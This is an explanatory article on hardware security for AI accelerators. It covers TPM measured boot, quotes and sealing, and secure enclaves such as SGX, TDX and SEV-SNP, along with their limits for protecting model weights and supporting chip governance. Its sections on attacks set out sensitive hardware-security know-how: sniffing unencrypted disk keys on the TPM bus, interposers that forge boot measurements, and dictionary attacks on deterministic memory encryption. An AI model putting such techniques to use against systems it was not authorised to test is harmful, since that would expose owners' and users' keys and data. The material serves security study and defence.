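# Hardware security on AI accelerators: Trusted Platform Modules, secure enclaves and attestation

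## What the hardware must protect, and against whom

Hardware security on AI accelerators uses circuits, fixed code and secret keys inside a computer to protect what an AI system computes, and to let someone elsewhere check what the machine is running. An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI training and inference, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs or Google's TPUs. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a standardised security component that stores keys, records what software a machine has booted and signs reports of that record. A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. Attestation is a signed report of a device's identity and software, which another party checks before trusting the device.

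Suppose a developer rents accelerators in a data centre it does not own to run a model with 70 billion weights, the numbers set during training. At two bytes each, the weights take up 140 gigabytes, so the developer must spread them over at least two Nvidia H100 cards with 80 gigabytes of memory each and run its customers' questions through all of them. By default, the developer can learn very little about the machines it rents. It can read the provider's console, which shows a machine type and a region, and check through the operating system which firmware (the low-level software that controls a device) the cards are running. Both kinds of information come through software that the provider administers, or that an intruder may have replaced.

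*Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2022), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the move to the cloud as a loss of visibility and control over the underlying machines. Its example is LoJax, malware that researchers discovered in August 2018. LoJax was stored in the firmware that starts the computer, so it survived reinstallation of the operating system. Virus scans run from within the operating system could not detect it and would have reported an infected server as clean.

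The model weights are the most obvious target, and nobody can recall a stolen copy. The next is users' data, which belongs to people who did not choose the data centre. The chip's secret keys have no value in themselves, but *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attacker who copies a private key could use it to report false information. The hardware must therefore also protect the accuracy of the chip's reports. Developers rely on these reports when deciding whether to send the weights, and accurate reports may be all that a government needs from the hardware if it wants to know where a chip is or how much computation it has done.

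### Hashes, signatures and the root of trust

A *hash* is a short fixed-length value computed from data of any length. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file into 256 bits, and changing one letter of the file produces a very different result. The best known general way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash is to try about 2^128 files, which is infeasible. A hash can therefore identify a large piece of firmware. Security engineers call a hash of firmware, software or configuration a *measurement*, which does not by itself show who computed it.

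A *digital signature* supplies that. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature *s* from the message *m*. Anyone with the public key can check *s* against *m*, and the check succeeds only if the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. The check does not establish that the message is true, because a chip with a genuine key and corrupted measuring code will produce a valid signature on a false statement.

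To confirm that a public key belongs to a real accelerator and not to a program imitating one, the developer checks its *certificate*, a signed statement that a given key belongs to a given device or organisation. The manufacturer uses a root key to sign certificates for a few intermediate keys, and uses those to sign a certificate for each chip. The developer needs only the manufacturer's root public key in advance and can check the chain one signature at a time. This is convenient, but it relies heavily on the manufacturer, because anyone who obtains a leaked root key can sign false certificates that pass every check.

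*Symmetric encryption* scrambles and unscrambles data with one shared secret key. It is fast enough for a processor to apply to everything it writes to memory. Encryption alone hides data but does not show whether someone has altered it, so designs that need to detect changes add a check value to each block.

If each piece of software checks the next, the chain must start with something that nothing else on the machine checks, called the *root of trust*. Bartock and colleagues describe it in several platforms as code in read-only memory. O'Reilly's *Root of Trust* adds the other common component, a root key stored in fuses, which are bits that the factory can set once and nobody can change back. Nobody can patch a mistake in read-only code, so Bartock and colleagues recommend keeping the root as small as possible.

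Two procedures build on the root. *Secure boot* starts only code that carries a valid signature. *Measured boot* records a hash of each piece of code before it starts, whether or not anyone has approved the code, and usually stores the record in a TPM. An old firmware version with a known flaw still carries the maker's valid signature, so secure boot will accept it unless the maker has blocked old versions. Measured boot will not stop it either, but a remote party can use the hash to identify which version is running.

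### What confidential computing leaves out

The everyday word "secure" covers several properties that security engineers treat separately. *Confidentiality* means that only authorised parties can read the weights or the prompts. *Integrity* means that nobody can alter them, or the code that handles them, without detection. *Authenticity* means that a message or a piece of code really comes from its apparent source. *Availability* means that the machine works when its user needs it. A system can have one of these properties without another. For example, signed firmware that anybody can download is authentic but not confidential.

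*Confidential computing* protects data while a machine processes it, by doing the work inside an attested trusted execution environment (TEE). The Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry body that promotes the practice, defines a TEE by data confidentiality, data integrity and code integrity. Its *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) leaves availability out of the definition and lists denial-of-service attacks as out of scope. This is because the host, meaning the provider's side of the machine, still allocates processor time, memory and network bandwidth and can withdraw them at any time, as Reshetova and Bilbao's *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* explains. Bertani's *Confidential Computing* compares the threat models of Intel's, AMD's, Arm's and IBM's designs and finds that all four exclude denial of service against the customer's virtual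 machine.

A developer using a provider's data centre can tolerate this gap, because if the provider shuts down the machines, the developer loses time and money but the weights stay secret. The gap is a bigger problem for a government that relies on a chip's reports, because the chip's owner can disconnect it to avoid an unwelcome report. Any rule that relies on attestation must therefore specify what happens when no report arrives.

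### The attackers, in order of power

A remote intruder has the least access of any attacker. They can reach the machine only over a network and must find a flaw in software that listens for connections. Traditional threat models mainly covered remote intruders and malicious programs already on the machine.

Another tenant is better placed to attack, because cloud providers run several customers' *virtual machines* (software versions of a whole computer) on one physical server. A program called the hypervisor keeps them apart, and a hostile customer can look for flaws in it. The customer can also time how quickly shared parts of the processor respond and infer from that what a neighbour is doing. A leak through timing, power use or similar traces is called a *side channel*. The Confidential Computing Consortium notes that some side channels need no physical access, and Bertani finds that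 architectural side channels are out of scope for all four chip designs, which customers may not expect given the word "confidential".

A host administrator controls the hypervisor. Without special hardware, the host has unlimited access to the customer's data, according to Reshetova and Bilbao. Confidential computing exists mainly to remove that access. This is useful even if the provider is honest, because the host software is large and a customer who need not trust it has fewer flaws to worry about. A misbehaving host still has considerable power. It can try to load altered firmware before the virtual machine starts, which attestation should reveal. It can also feed the running machine false inputs that look normal, such as the wrong time or predictable "random" numbers. An attacker can guess keys made from predictable numbers, however well the hardware encrypts the memory that holds them.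 France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, concludes that customers must harden their workloads against the host, and that confidential computing is not sufficient on its own to secure an entire system.

The next adversary is an owner with physical access to the machine. Makers of embedded devices, the small computers inside other products, have long had to plan for such owners. A draft threat model for attestation from MITRE (2026), an American non-profit research organisation, makes physical access one of the main differences between adversaries in embedded systems and those in the cloud. Confidential computing protects against some physical attacks. The Confidential Computing Consortium counts what it calls basic physical attacks as in scope: reading data out of memory chips, listening on the wires between components, and plugging a hostile device into a port. It excludes attacks that need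 long or invasive access, such as scraping a chip open or probing it with an electron microscope. It also acknowledges "grey areas" between the two that only some vendors cover.

The most capable attacker is a state with a laboratory. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assumes such an attacker can edit circuits on a finished chip or reverse-engineer it completely, but argues that the threat is limited because nobody can afford to do this to thousands of chips one by one. That argument holds only if each chip has its own secrets, since if a whole product line shared a key, one successful attack would break every unit. Ansari worries more about the supply chain, where a state could insert a flaw during design, packaging or manufacture and have the factory copy it into an entire production run. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*,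 evaluate the available countermeasures and find that no single one gives enough protection. The consortium puts supply-chain attacks on the processor outside its scope, so the standard guarantees of confidential computing do not cover them.

The boundaries between these attackers also change over time. O'Gara and colleagues observe that electron microscopes and focused ion beams, which are used to image and edit chips, are getting cheaper.

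### When the owner is the attacker

That order ranks attackers by what they can reach. It leaves out how much they will spend and whether they mind discovery. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, sorts the problem that way. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) uses three settings, whose definitions O'Gara and colleagues adopt:

- *Minimally adversarial*: attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. A large cloud company with a reputation to lose would usually belong here.
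- *Covertly adversarial*: attackers will spend substantial resources but still want to stay hidden. One can imagine a firm that under-reports its training runs while keeping its licence to buy chips.
- *Openly adversarial*: attackers will spend very significant resources and do not care who finds out. A government that already holds smuggled chips has little left to hide.

The settings require different hardware. Interference with a *tamper-evident* device leaves signs that an inspector can find. This deters a covert attacker if inspections actually take place, but it does not stop someone who attacks openly. According to CNAS, tamper evidence may be enough where occasional physical inspection is feasible, and Ansari defends the same standard by analogy with nuclear inspections.

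By "adversary" CNAS means anyone who tries to get around the mechanism, including an ordinary company avoiding a regulation. Existing products struggle against this kind of adversary because, as O'Gara and colleagues explain, chip security developed largely to protect users from others who wanted their data or control of their machines. In that situation the owner locks the server room, installs updates and has no reason to attack the chip. When the same chip is used to report on its owner, that help disappears. The owner has unlimited time and privacy to attack the chip, can ruin a few others for practice, and would prefer to skip updates that close security holes.

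Ansari cites a finding by RAND, an American research organisation, that the H100's security features were designed for clouds with many tenants and "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". CNAS likewise says that makers of commercial products do not typically design them to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

Some products already restrict what their owners can do. CNAS mentions the iPhone, which blocks unauthorised applications, and video games that use a TPM to catch cheats. These examples show that such restrictions are feasible, but they are weak evidence that the restrictions would hold on AI chips, where a successful attack could bring a military or commercial advantage.

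Someone renting a data centre has a problem similar to the government's, because both rely on a distant chip held by a party that might gain by deceiving them. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) says that protecting weights from theft and protecting governance mechanisms from evasion share much of the same threat model. The main difference is the setting, since a provider's contracts and reputation give it reasons to behave that a smuggler lacks.

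### The parts of a server

An AI server has an ordinary processor (the CPU) that runs the operating system and sends work to several accelerators, each with its own fast memory. A small separate computer, the management controller, lets staff restart and update the server remotely. Bartock and colleagues list memory modules, boot firmware, management controllers and accelerator cards among the parts that attackers target, so protecting only the CPU would leave these other parts exposed.

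| Part | What it does or holds | Mechanism that guards it |
|---|---|---|
| CPU | Runs the operating system and the developer's control program | Secure boot for the firmware; a TEE for the developer's virtual machine |
| Main memory | Holds weights and prompts on their way to the accelerators | Encryption by the CPU, for the parts that belong to a TEE |
| TPM | Holds keys and the hashes from measured boot | Its own protected storage, which covers keys and records and leaves weights and prompts to other parts |
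| Management controller | Restarts and updates the server | Signed firmware, and measurement where the maker supports it |
| Accelerator and its memory | Hold weights and user data during the computation | The accelerator's own root of trust and signed firmware; on some models, a TEE of its own |
| Links between CPU and accelerators, and between accelerators | Carry weights, prompts and intermediate results | Encryption of the traffic, where both ends support it |

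Each mechanism covers only part of the machine. A TPM's boot record covers an accelerator's firmware only if the boot software measured that firmware. A TEE in the CPU protects the weights until they move to the accelerator, which has its own firmware and memory and quite possibly a different manufacturer. The developer with 140 gigabytes of weights on two cards therefore needs sound evidence about the CPU and both accelerators, and some assurance that the devices that signed the evidence are the ones that will receive the data.

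## How a Trusted Platform Module works

A developer who wants evidence about a rented server's CPU will usually start with the server's TPM. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, writes the standard that TPM makers follow. The group's *TPM 2.0 Library* lists version 185, from March 2026, as the latest, and separate specifications adapt the standard to PCs, phones, embedded devices and virtual machines.

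The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) defines a TPM as a component whose state is separate from the computer it reports on. The computer can affect that state only by sending commands from a fixed list. The TPM lets an outsider find out whether someone has compromised the computer's trusted computing base, which is the hardware and software that enforce its security rules. The group stresses that the TPM itself is "not the trusted computing base of a system".

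The TPM relies on code running on the CPU to inspect the machine. When the computer restarts, a small piece of starting code computes the first hashes and sends them to the TPM, which stores them and later signs reports of them. The Trusted Computing Group treats measuring, storing and reporting as three separate roots of trust. A buyer cannot test these roots directly but can look at how the maker built them, for instance through an outside evaluator's certificate.

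### Measured boot and the extend formula

A TPM keeps measurements in *platform configuration registers*, each the length of one hash. When the machine restarts, the registers return to a fixed starting value, which is all zeros for most of them. Apart from a reset, software can change a register only by *extending* it, which makes the TPM compute

new value = H(old value || measurement)

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256 and || means joining two values end to end.

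In a simple boot sequence, the starting code hashes the firmware, extends a register with the result and then starts the firmware. The firmware does the same for the boot loader, the program that finds and starts the operating system. The boot loader does the same for the kernel, the operating system's core. If the three measurements are *f*, *b* and *k*, the register then holds H(H(H(0 || *f*) || *b*) || *k*).

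Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so suppose that H works on three-digit numbers. It joins the old value and the measurement into a six-digit number, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. The approved firmware, boot loader and kernel have the measurements 214, 583 and 907. The register starts at 000, and the first extension gives 214, because 000214 is smaller than 997. The second joins 214 and 583 into 214583, which leaves a remainder of 228. The third joins 228 and 907 into 228907, which leaves 594.

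| What boots | Measurements in order | Register after each step |
|---|---|---|
| Approved software | 214, 583, 907 | 214, 228, 594 |
| Altered boot loader | 214, 584, 907 | 214, 229, 597 |
| Boot loader and kernel in reverse order | 214, 907, 583 | 214, 552, 245 |

A change of one in the boot loader's measurement alters the final value, and so does a change of order.

An attacker who controls the altered boot loader would like to return the register to 594. With this toy function, the attacker can easily do so with one more extension, using the number 797. With SHA-256, finding a measurement that produces a chosen register value would take about 2^256 attempts. The firmware also records the boot loader's hash before the boot loader runs, so a malicious boot loader can send a false hash for the kernel but cannot remove its own.

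No earlier code hashes the starting code. If an attacker replaces it, the replacement can send the TPM the hashes of the approved software, and every later value will look right.

A verifier, the party that checks the evidence, cannot work out the individual measurements from a register's final value alone, so the host keeps a log of them in ordinary storage. The verifier repeats the extensions listed in the log and checks whether they produce the register's value. The log needs no separate protection against forgery, because a false entry would produce a different value.

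The verifier must still decide which entries are acceptable. According to the Trusted Computing Group, platform makers often cannot know who signed all the code on a machine, because it comes from many suppliers. A verifier can compare each hash with a list of reference values, which someone must extend after every update. It can also judge code by its signer, if the boot software recorded the signer. Signers stay the same across updates, but a trusted signer may have signed a version with a known flaw. The group therefore says it is often necessary to record both the hash and the signer.

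### Keys and quotes

Anyone can report a false register value, so the verifier needs a signature from a genuine TPM. Each TPM holds a secret random seed from which it derives an *endorsement key*. The manufacturer normally supplies a certificate for the public half of this key. Because the endorsement key acts as a permanent serial number, anyone who recorded its uses could link a machine's activities. The Trusted Computing Group therefore encourages using a separate *attestation key* to sign reports.

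Host software could write a false report on the TPM's state and submit it to the TPM for signing as ordinary data. To prevent this forgery, the TPM puts a fixed marker at the start of every report it generates on its own state, and does not use the attestation key to sign outside data that begins with the same marker.

The verifier also needs to know that the attestation key and the certified endorsement key are in the same TPM. A certificate authority can test this by encrypting a random challenge so that only the holder of the endorsement key can recover it. The encrypted package also identifies the attestation key, and the TPM returns the challenge only if that key is loaded. When the authority receives the correct challenge, it issues a certificate for the attestation key.

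With those keys in place, the developer can ask for a *quote*, a signed statement of register values:

1. The developer's verifier chooses a fresh random number and sends it to the server with a list of registers.
2. The TPM joins the values of those registers, hashes them, and signs the result together with the random number.
3. The host sends back the quote, the register values, the log and the certificates.
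4. The verifier checks the certificates, the signature and the random number. It recomputes the hash from the register values, replays the log and compares the entries with its reference values.

The random number stops the host from sending a genuine quote that it saved before someone changed the software. In step 3, the host reads the register values separately because a TPM 2.0 quote contains only their combined hash, and the values may change between the two operations. The Trusted Computing Group suggests reading them before and after the quote, or repeating the quote until they match.

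A valid quote shows only that a genuine TPM signed it, not which computer the TPM is in. To link the two, the standard defines a *platform certificate*, in which the computer's maker certifies that a particular TPM belongs to a particular machine. A developer who doesn't check this certificate could accept a valid quote from a server that never handles the weights.

Quotes also depend on their signature scheme, and an attacker with a large quantum computer could break the schemes that most TPMs use and forge quotes. Milburn (2026), in *New TPM 2.0 specification aims to enhance security against quantum threats*, reports that version 185 adds two algorithms designed to resist such attacks, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures. The new standard does not by itself add these algorithms to servers with older TPMs.

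### Sealing

*Sealing* a secret means that the TPM will release it only if the registers hold the required values. The owner gives the TPM the secret, such as the key to an encrypted disk, and a policy that contains a hash of those values. The TPM encrypts the secret under keys derived from a seed that never leaves the TPM. The host can then keep the encrypted package on an ordinary disk, where an intruder could delete it but not read it.

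When software requests the secret, the TPM hashes the current register values and compares the result with the policy. In the toy example, a secret sealed to 594 would stay locked after the altered boot loader produced 597. The developer could seal the key that unlocks the model weights this way, so that a server with unapproved boot software could not unlock them. This check does not require a remote verifier to be online.

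A legitimate update also changes the registers, so if an administrator updates the firmware without preparation, the machine will be unable to unlock its disk. Owners therefore reseal the secret before an update or keep a recovery key elsewhere. TPM 2.0 also supports policies that let the holder of a chosen signing key approve new register values.

Sealing protects the secret until the TPM releases it. After that, the secret is in the computer's main memory, and its safety depends on the software running on that computer.

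### Discrete, firmware and virtual TPMs

The standard specifies the TPM's commands but not its physical form. A *discrete TPM* is a separate chip with its own processor and memory. A slow set of wires, called a *bus*, connects it to the rest of the machine. Attackers who take over the host's software can still interact with the TPM only through its commands. The bus is the weak point because someone who opens the server can physically access it.

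A *firmware TPM* is code that runs on the host's own processor in a special mode, using memory that the processor can reach only in that mode. The Linux kernel document *TPM Security* gives Intel's Platform Trust Technology as an example. A firmware TPM has no external bus to tap, but it shares hardware with the system it reports on and is open to different attacks. Most hardened environments still require a discrete chip, according to the same document.

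A *virtual TPM* is software that gives a virtual machine its own registers and keys. Customers who rent a virtual machine normally see a virtual TPM rather than the server's physical one. If the virtual TPM runs as an ordinary program on the host, a host administrator could copy its keys and sign any quote. A virtual TPM protects against malware inside the virtual machine, but its quotes are poor evidence for a customer who doesn't trust the provider, unless it runs somewhere the provider cannot reach, such as a secure enclave.

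All three forms contain code that may have flaws. For most of the TPM's history, users could not check that code. The Trusted Computing Group acknowledged in *New TPM specification redefines firmware security for connected devices* (2025) that users "could only assume the TPM was working correctly", because nobody could prove cryptographically which firmware it was running. The updated specification added a way to prove this.

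### What a boot record leaves out

Measured boot does not stop bad software from running. Unless the owner has sealed a necessary secret to approved register values, someone has to check the quote and withhold the weights if the values don't match.

A TPM also does not run the user's workload, because it has too little memory and too slow a connection to process a model. The standard's simplest command for recording an event accepts at most 1,024 bytes, so sending 140 gigabytes of weights through it would take about 137 million commands. In practice, the CPU hashes a large file and sends the TPM only the hash.

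Products that use a TPM to protect AI models therefore need other hardware as well. The Trusted Computing Group describes a demonstration that uses a firmware TPM from SecEdge, one of its members, on edge devices, which process data near its source. The group promotes the TPM as the foundation of the arrangement, but by its own account a trusted application in a secure enclave verifies, decrypts and loads the protected software.

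The TPM does not protect main memory, so the administrator of a host that runs the approved kernel and produces a valid quote can still copy model weights from memory if the kernel permits it.

Another limit is that boot software measures a program only when loading it. If an attacker exploits a flaw in the running kernel a month later, the registers do not change, and a quote taken after the attack will still match the reference values. The fresh random number proves that the TPM signed the quote recently, but the measurements still date from when the programs were loaded.

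More frequent restarts limit how long such an intrusion can last, but they also interrupt work. Some processors can begin a new chain of measurements without a restart, which the standard calls a *dynamic* root of trust. The new chain still records software only as it loads, so it also misses changes made afterward.

### Attacks on the bus

The TPM standard includes the path between the CPU and the TPM among the things that must behave correctly. For a discrete TPM, that path is a set of wires on a circuit board, and several researchers have shown that it is unsafe to assume that they behave correctly.

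The simplest attacks only read the traffic on the bus. By default, a TPM that releases a sealed disk key sends it across the bus unencrypted. wolfSSL's *Hardware-Backed Security Using wolfTPM with SPDM* reports that people have used a Raspberry Pi Pico, a $5 hobbyist circuit board, to capture encryption keys during boot. wolfSSL sells software that encrypts this traffic, so it has an interest in the threat, but the Linux kernel documentation also reports successful attacks on TPM-based disk encryption in both Windows and Linux. In these attacks, the registers and the policy worked as designed, but the key was exposed because the design left the TPM's reply unencrypted.

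An *interposer* is more powerful because it sits between the processor and the TPM and can change the data passing between them. NCC Group's *TPM Genie* presented interposer attacks on the TPM's serial bus. The Linux kernel documentation describes the TPM Genie as a simple external device that an attacker can install in a couple of seconds. The attacker can then replace the machine's true measurements with those of an untampered machine, so that the TPM signs a quote for software that is not running and releases the secrets sealed to that software. *Protecting TPM Commands from Active Interposers*, a 2022 talk at the Open Source Firmware Conference, put the cost of the equipment needed to compromise TPMs on modern servers at under $30.

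In a data centre, an owner who wants to deceive a government, or a technician who wants a customer's keys, can easily afford the equipment at these prices and does not have to open a chip. An unprotected discrete TPM therefore does not do what Bartock and colleagues suggest a hardware root of trust can do, which is strengthen other security checks even where physical security is lacking.

Attackers may not need physical access to the server. Some servers already have small programmable chips on the path between the processor and the TPM. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026) warns that someone who takes over such a chip remotely might turn it into an interposer.

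The standard's first defense is the *encrypted session*. The processor and the TPM agree on a secret, add a check value to each command and response, and encrypt sensitive contents. This prevents a listener from reading those contents. It works against an interposer only if the processor has agreed on the secret with the real TPM. Early in the boot, the processor may have no way to tell whether it has, so an interposer could substitute its own key.

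Linux checks for an interposer after the machine has booted. At startup, the kernel has the TPM create a temporary key, which changes whenever the TPM resets, and uses it to protect its sessions with the TPM. After boot, ordinary software can use the endorsement certificate to confirm that the key came from the genuine TPM. If the check succeeds, the kernel's exchanges with the TPM were secure from the start. If it fails, an interposer is present and may already have the secrets used during boot.

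The Trusted Computing Group's *CPU to TPM Bus Protection Guidance* (2023) covered attackers trying to obtain secrets that cross the bus. The 2026 guidance, still a draft for public comment, also covers attackers who corrupt the processor's boot firmware. This matters because some earlier schemes gave the early boot software a fixed secret to identify itself to the TPM, and corrupted software could misuse that secret.

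The draft relies on a second root of trust inside the processor's package. This root hashes the early firmware directly, so an interposer on the TPM's bus cannot replace those measurements. It uses a standard called DICE to derive a signing key from the measurements and a secret unique to the chip, so different firmware produces a different key. The processor then uses this key to open an encrypted session with the TPM and records that TPM's identity. A remote verifier can check both devices and see whether they are the expected pair.

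If an interposer drops commands, the processor's firmware detects that they are missing and makes its current key unusable, which also locks any secrets tied to that key. False measurements inserted from outside only make the register values differ from the expected ones, so the machine fails its check. The Trusted Computing Group leaves several attacks out of scope, including opening either chip's package, reading secrets from main memory and exploiting unknown bugs in approved firmware.

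The case for a separate TPM chip is weaker once the processor has its own root of trust. A contributor to the Linux kernel discussion *Documenting the proposal for TPM 2.0 security* argued in 2018 that if the CPU has the technology needed to secure its link to the TPM, one might as well put the TPM in the CPU. The group's 2026 draft keeps the discrete TPM because the processor's root of trust may lack the TPM's more advanced functions. Integrating the TPM into the processor removes the cheapest attack, but it also makes the owner rely more heavily on one chip and its manufacturer.

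### What a host's TPM can report about an accelerator

On a typical server, the boot firmware hashes an accelerator card's *option ROM*, a small program stored on the card that the host's CPU runs during startup. The boot record may also cover the driver, the software the operating system uses to control the card, if something measures the driver before it loads. Both programs run on the CPU, but the accelerator also has its own controllers, which run separate firmware. Checking the option ROM's hash does not verify that firmware.

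Some accelerators receive part of their firmware from the host each time they start. The host can hash this firmware before sending it and extend a TPM register with the hash. A quote then shows which firmware the host measured, but not whether the accelerator accepted it or is still running it. Malicious firmware already on the accelerator could accept the approved firmware and ignore it.

If the boot firmware and the card both support a suitable protocol, the firmware can also request the card's own measurements and extend them into the TPM. The quote is then good evidence of which measurements the host recorded. The TPM's signature does not make those measurements any more likely to be accurate, since that depends on the card's root of trust and the key that signed them.

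A server may contain eight accelerators, and the hypervisor controls which ones a customer's virtual machine receives. The TPM's quote identifies the server's boot software but does not by itself link that software to the two cards that will hold the developer's weights. It also cannot show whether those cards encrypt their memory or traffic. For that, the developer needs signed reports from the cards themselves.

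## How secure enclaves differ from Trusted Platform Modules

A server's TPM can sign an accurate report on the boot software, but it does not stop an administrator from copying the model weights out of main memory. Secure enclaves are designed to prevent that copying. Apple uses the name "Secure Enclave" for a different kind of hardware from the kind that cloud customers rent.

### Two kinds of secure enclave

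Apple's Secure Enclave is a small separate processor inside the main chip of every iPhone since the 5s and of most other recent Apple devices. Apple's *The Secure Enclave* describes its read-only start-up code, separate operating system and encrypted memory region. According to Apple, it creates and stores the keys that encrypt files and checks fingerprints and faces. The design aims to keep these secrets safe even if an attacker takes over the main operating system. In newer devices, the Secure Enclave generates a random root key during manufacture and writes it into fuses, so neither Apple nor its suppliers can keep a copy. A companion storage chip counts wrong passcodes and erases the protected data after too many (ten on an iPhone).

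Apple decides what software runs in the Secure Enclave. The start-up code accepts only an operating system with a valid signature. An app developer can ask the Secure Enclave to create or use a key but cannot load a program into it. In that respect it is closer to a TPM than to the TEEs in a data centre.

A data-centre TEE is a protected mode of the main processor that runs code the customer chooses. The cryptographer David Wong points out on his blog that a TEE therefore offers more functions than a TPM. It also runs at the main processor's speed and can use a large part of the server's memory, which a developer needs to load 140 gigabytes of model weights.

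### How a CPU keeps out its own operating system

An operating system can normally read the memory of every program it runs. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) stops it from reading the memory of a program, or part of a program, that runs inside an enclave. Costan and Devadas's *Intel SGX Explained* gives the example of a cloud service that processes medical images. The code that decrypts an image, analyses it and encrypts the result goes inside the enclave. The code that receives and stores the encrypted files can stay outside because it never handles a readable image.

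Setting up and running an enclave takes four steps:

1. The CPU sets aside a region of main memory. It blocks the operating system, the hypervisor and attached devices from reading or writing there.
2. The operating system asks the CPU to copy the program into that region in pages of 4 kilobytes. The CPU records which enclave owns each page and hashes the contents as they arrive.
3. The operating system asks the CPU to mark the enclave as ready. The hash is now final, and the operating system can no longer load pages this way.
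4. The program runs. Other software can enter the enclave only through special instructions. If something interrupts the program, the CPU saves its working values inside the enclave and replaces them with dummy values before the operating system takes over.

The final hash is the *launch measurement*. A malicious operating system can load an altered program in step 2, but the measurement will differ from the one the developer expects. The operating system can also read everything it loads, so the developer must leave secrets out of the initial program and send them over an encrypted connection after checking the measurement.

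Access checks, rather than encryption, separate one enclave from another. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021) explains that data inside the processor's caches (its small, fast memories) is unencrypted, and that all SGX enclaves on a machine share one memory encryption key. The processor encrypts data when sending it to the memory modules, mainly to stop someone from reading the modules or the wires that lead to them.

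The access checks hide the contents of an enclave's memory, but the operating system still manages its pages and can observe which ones the program touches and in what order. Costan and Devadas found no defence in SGX against this or against cache timing, and concluded that a security-conscious developer could not rely on SGX for secure remote computation. They studied the first version, but the problem persists. An Intel technical paper on memory protection (2026) says that one of the company's newer safeguards can give host software a finer side channel, precise to a single 64-byte line of memory. Programmers can reduce the leak by writing code whose memory accesses do not depend on secrets, but this is hard to do across a large program.

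### From one program to a whole virtual machine

Splitting an AI service into trusted and untrusted parts takes a lot of work, and the software that runs large models is designed to run on a full operating system. A *confidential virtual machine* avoids the split by putting the whole virtual machine inside the TEE. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP).

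In TDX, the hypervisor must go through Intel software called the TDX module to run a virtual machine or change its memory. According to Intel, the module runs in a reserved part of memory, and the CPU aborts any attempt by other software or by devices to access that memory.

The TDX module hashes the virtual machine's initial configuration and firmware into one register at launch. The virtual machine's own firmware can then extend four more registers, according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of confidential virtual machines in public clouds. These work much like a TPM's registers, so each virtual machine has its own short boot record. TDX customers also depend on SGX because, according to *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026), TDX passes this record to an SGX enclave, which signs it as a report that a remote party can check.

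SEV-SNP gives each virtual machine its own encryption key. The virtual machine marks each page of its memory as private or as shared with the host. A system-wide list called the reverse map table records the owner of each page, and the CPU uses it to stop the hypervisor from overwriting private pages or replacing them with old copies.

The table is vulnerable at start-up because AMD protects it using the table's own entries, which do not exist until a separate security processor on the chip creates them. Schlüter and Shinde (2025), in *RMPocalypse*, broke SEV-SNP by exploiting this circular dependence. Their attack shows that a TEE's guarantees depend on helper processors and set-up code that the customer never sees.

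In a presentation for AMD, Singh says SEV-SNP is not designed to protect against interference with voltages or data buses on a running machine, in addition to the usual exclusions for denial of service and some side channels.

### Variants of memory encryption

The original SGX encrypted memory and detected any change to it. The CPU kept a counter for each block of memory and increased it with every write. It protected those counters with further counters, in groups of eight, until the top level was small enough to keep on the chip. If someone replaced a block with an older encrypted copy (a *replay*), the copy's counter would be out of date and the check would fail. Apple's Secure Enclave uses a similar tree of counters, which is practical because it protects only a small region.

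Servers need far more protected memory. By Intel's figures, the limit rose from 256 megabytes to 512 gigabytes per processor, a factor of 2,048. Each extra level of the tree multiplies the protected memory by eight, so Intel would have needed four more levels with the same on-chip storage, and the CPU might have had to fetch extra data from memory at each one. Intel dropped the tree instead, which Johnson and colleagues describe as trading security for performance. The newer design still protects against hostile software, but it no longer detects when a physical attacker changes memory or replays old data.

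The replacement, AES-XTS, encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks, and each encrypted block depends only on the key, the address and the contents. The encryption is therefore *deterministic*, meaning that the same contents at the same address produce the same encrypted block until the key changes. Someone who reads a stolen memory module once learns little from this, but someone who watches the memory for a long time can see when a value returns and can build a dictionary that matches encrypted blocks to their contents. A block holding eight two-byte weights has too many possible values for a full dictionary, but a block that records a yes-or-no decision may have only two.

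In a doctoral dissertation, Wilke exploited this weakness on SEV-SNP by monitoring encrypted memory for changes. SEV-SNP stopped host software from writing to the encrypted memory but let it read. SGX and TDX restrict both, so the same approach does not directly work on them. Intel's server processors store an ownership mark with each 64-byte line of memory. If host software reads a line that belongs to a TDX virtual machine, the CPU returns a fixed pattern instead of the encrypted data. The host can still overwrite the line, but the CPU signals an error when the virtual machine next reads it. The host can therefore crash the virtual machine but cannot feed it false data.

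Some Intel processors can add a 28-bit check value to each line, a feature Intel calls cryptographic integrity. A random change to the data has about one chance in 268 million of passing the check. The check values take up memory space otherwise used to correct errors, which reduces reliability somewhat. They also do not stop a physical attacker from replaying a line, because the old data comes with its old check value. Intel offers this mode on its fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 models with performance cores, but it does not count devices inserted on the memory bus among the threats its encryption protects against. Intel (2025) kept that position after researchers extended an attack using such a device to machines with newer DDR5 memory.

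### TPM and TEE compared

| Property | TPM | TEE on a CPU |
|---|---|---|
| Key storage | Long-lived keys that survive a restart | Keys derived from secrets in the chip, or received after attestation |
| Boot record | The host's boot software, as that software reports it | What the host loaded into the TEE; in TDX, later stages too |
| Signed report | Yes, on its registers | Yes, on the launch measurement and the versions of the TEE's own components |
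| Ability to run user code | No | Yes |
| Secrecy of data in use | Only inside the TPM | Access checks inside the CPU, encryption outside it |
| Integrity of data in use | Only inside the TPM | Protected against host software; against physical attack, partial or absent on current servers |
| Protection from the host administrator | For the TPM's own keys | For the workload's memory, apart from side channels and shutdown |
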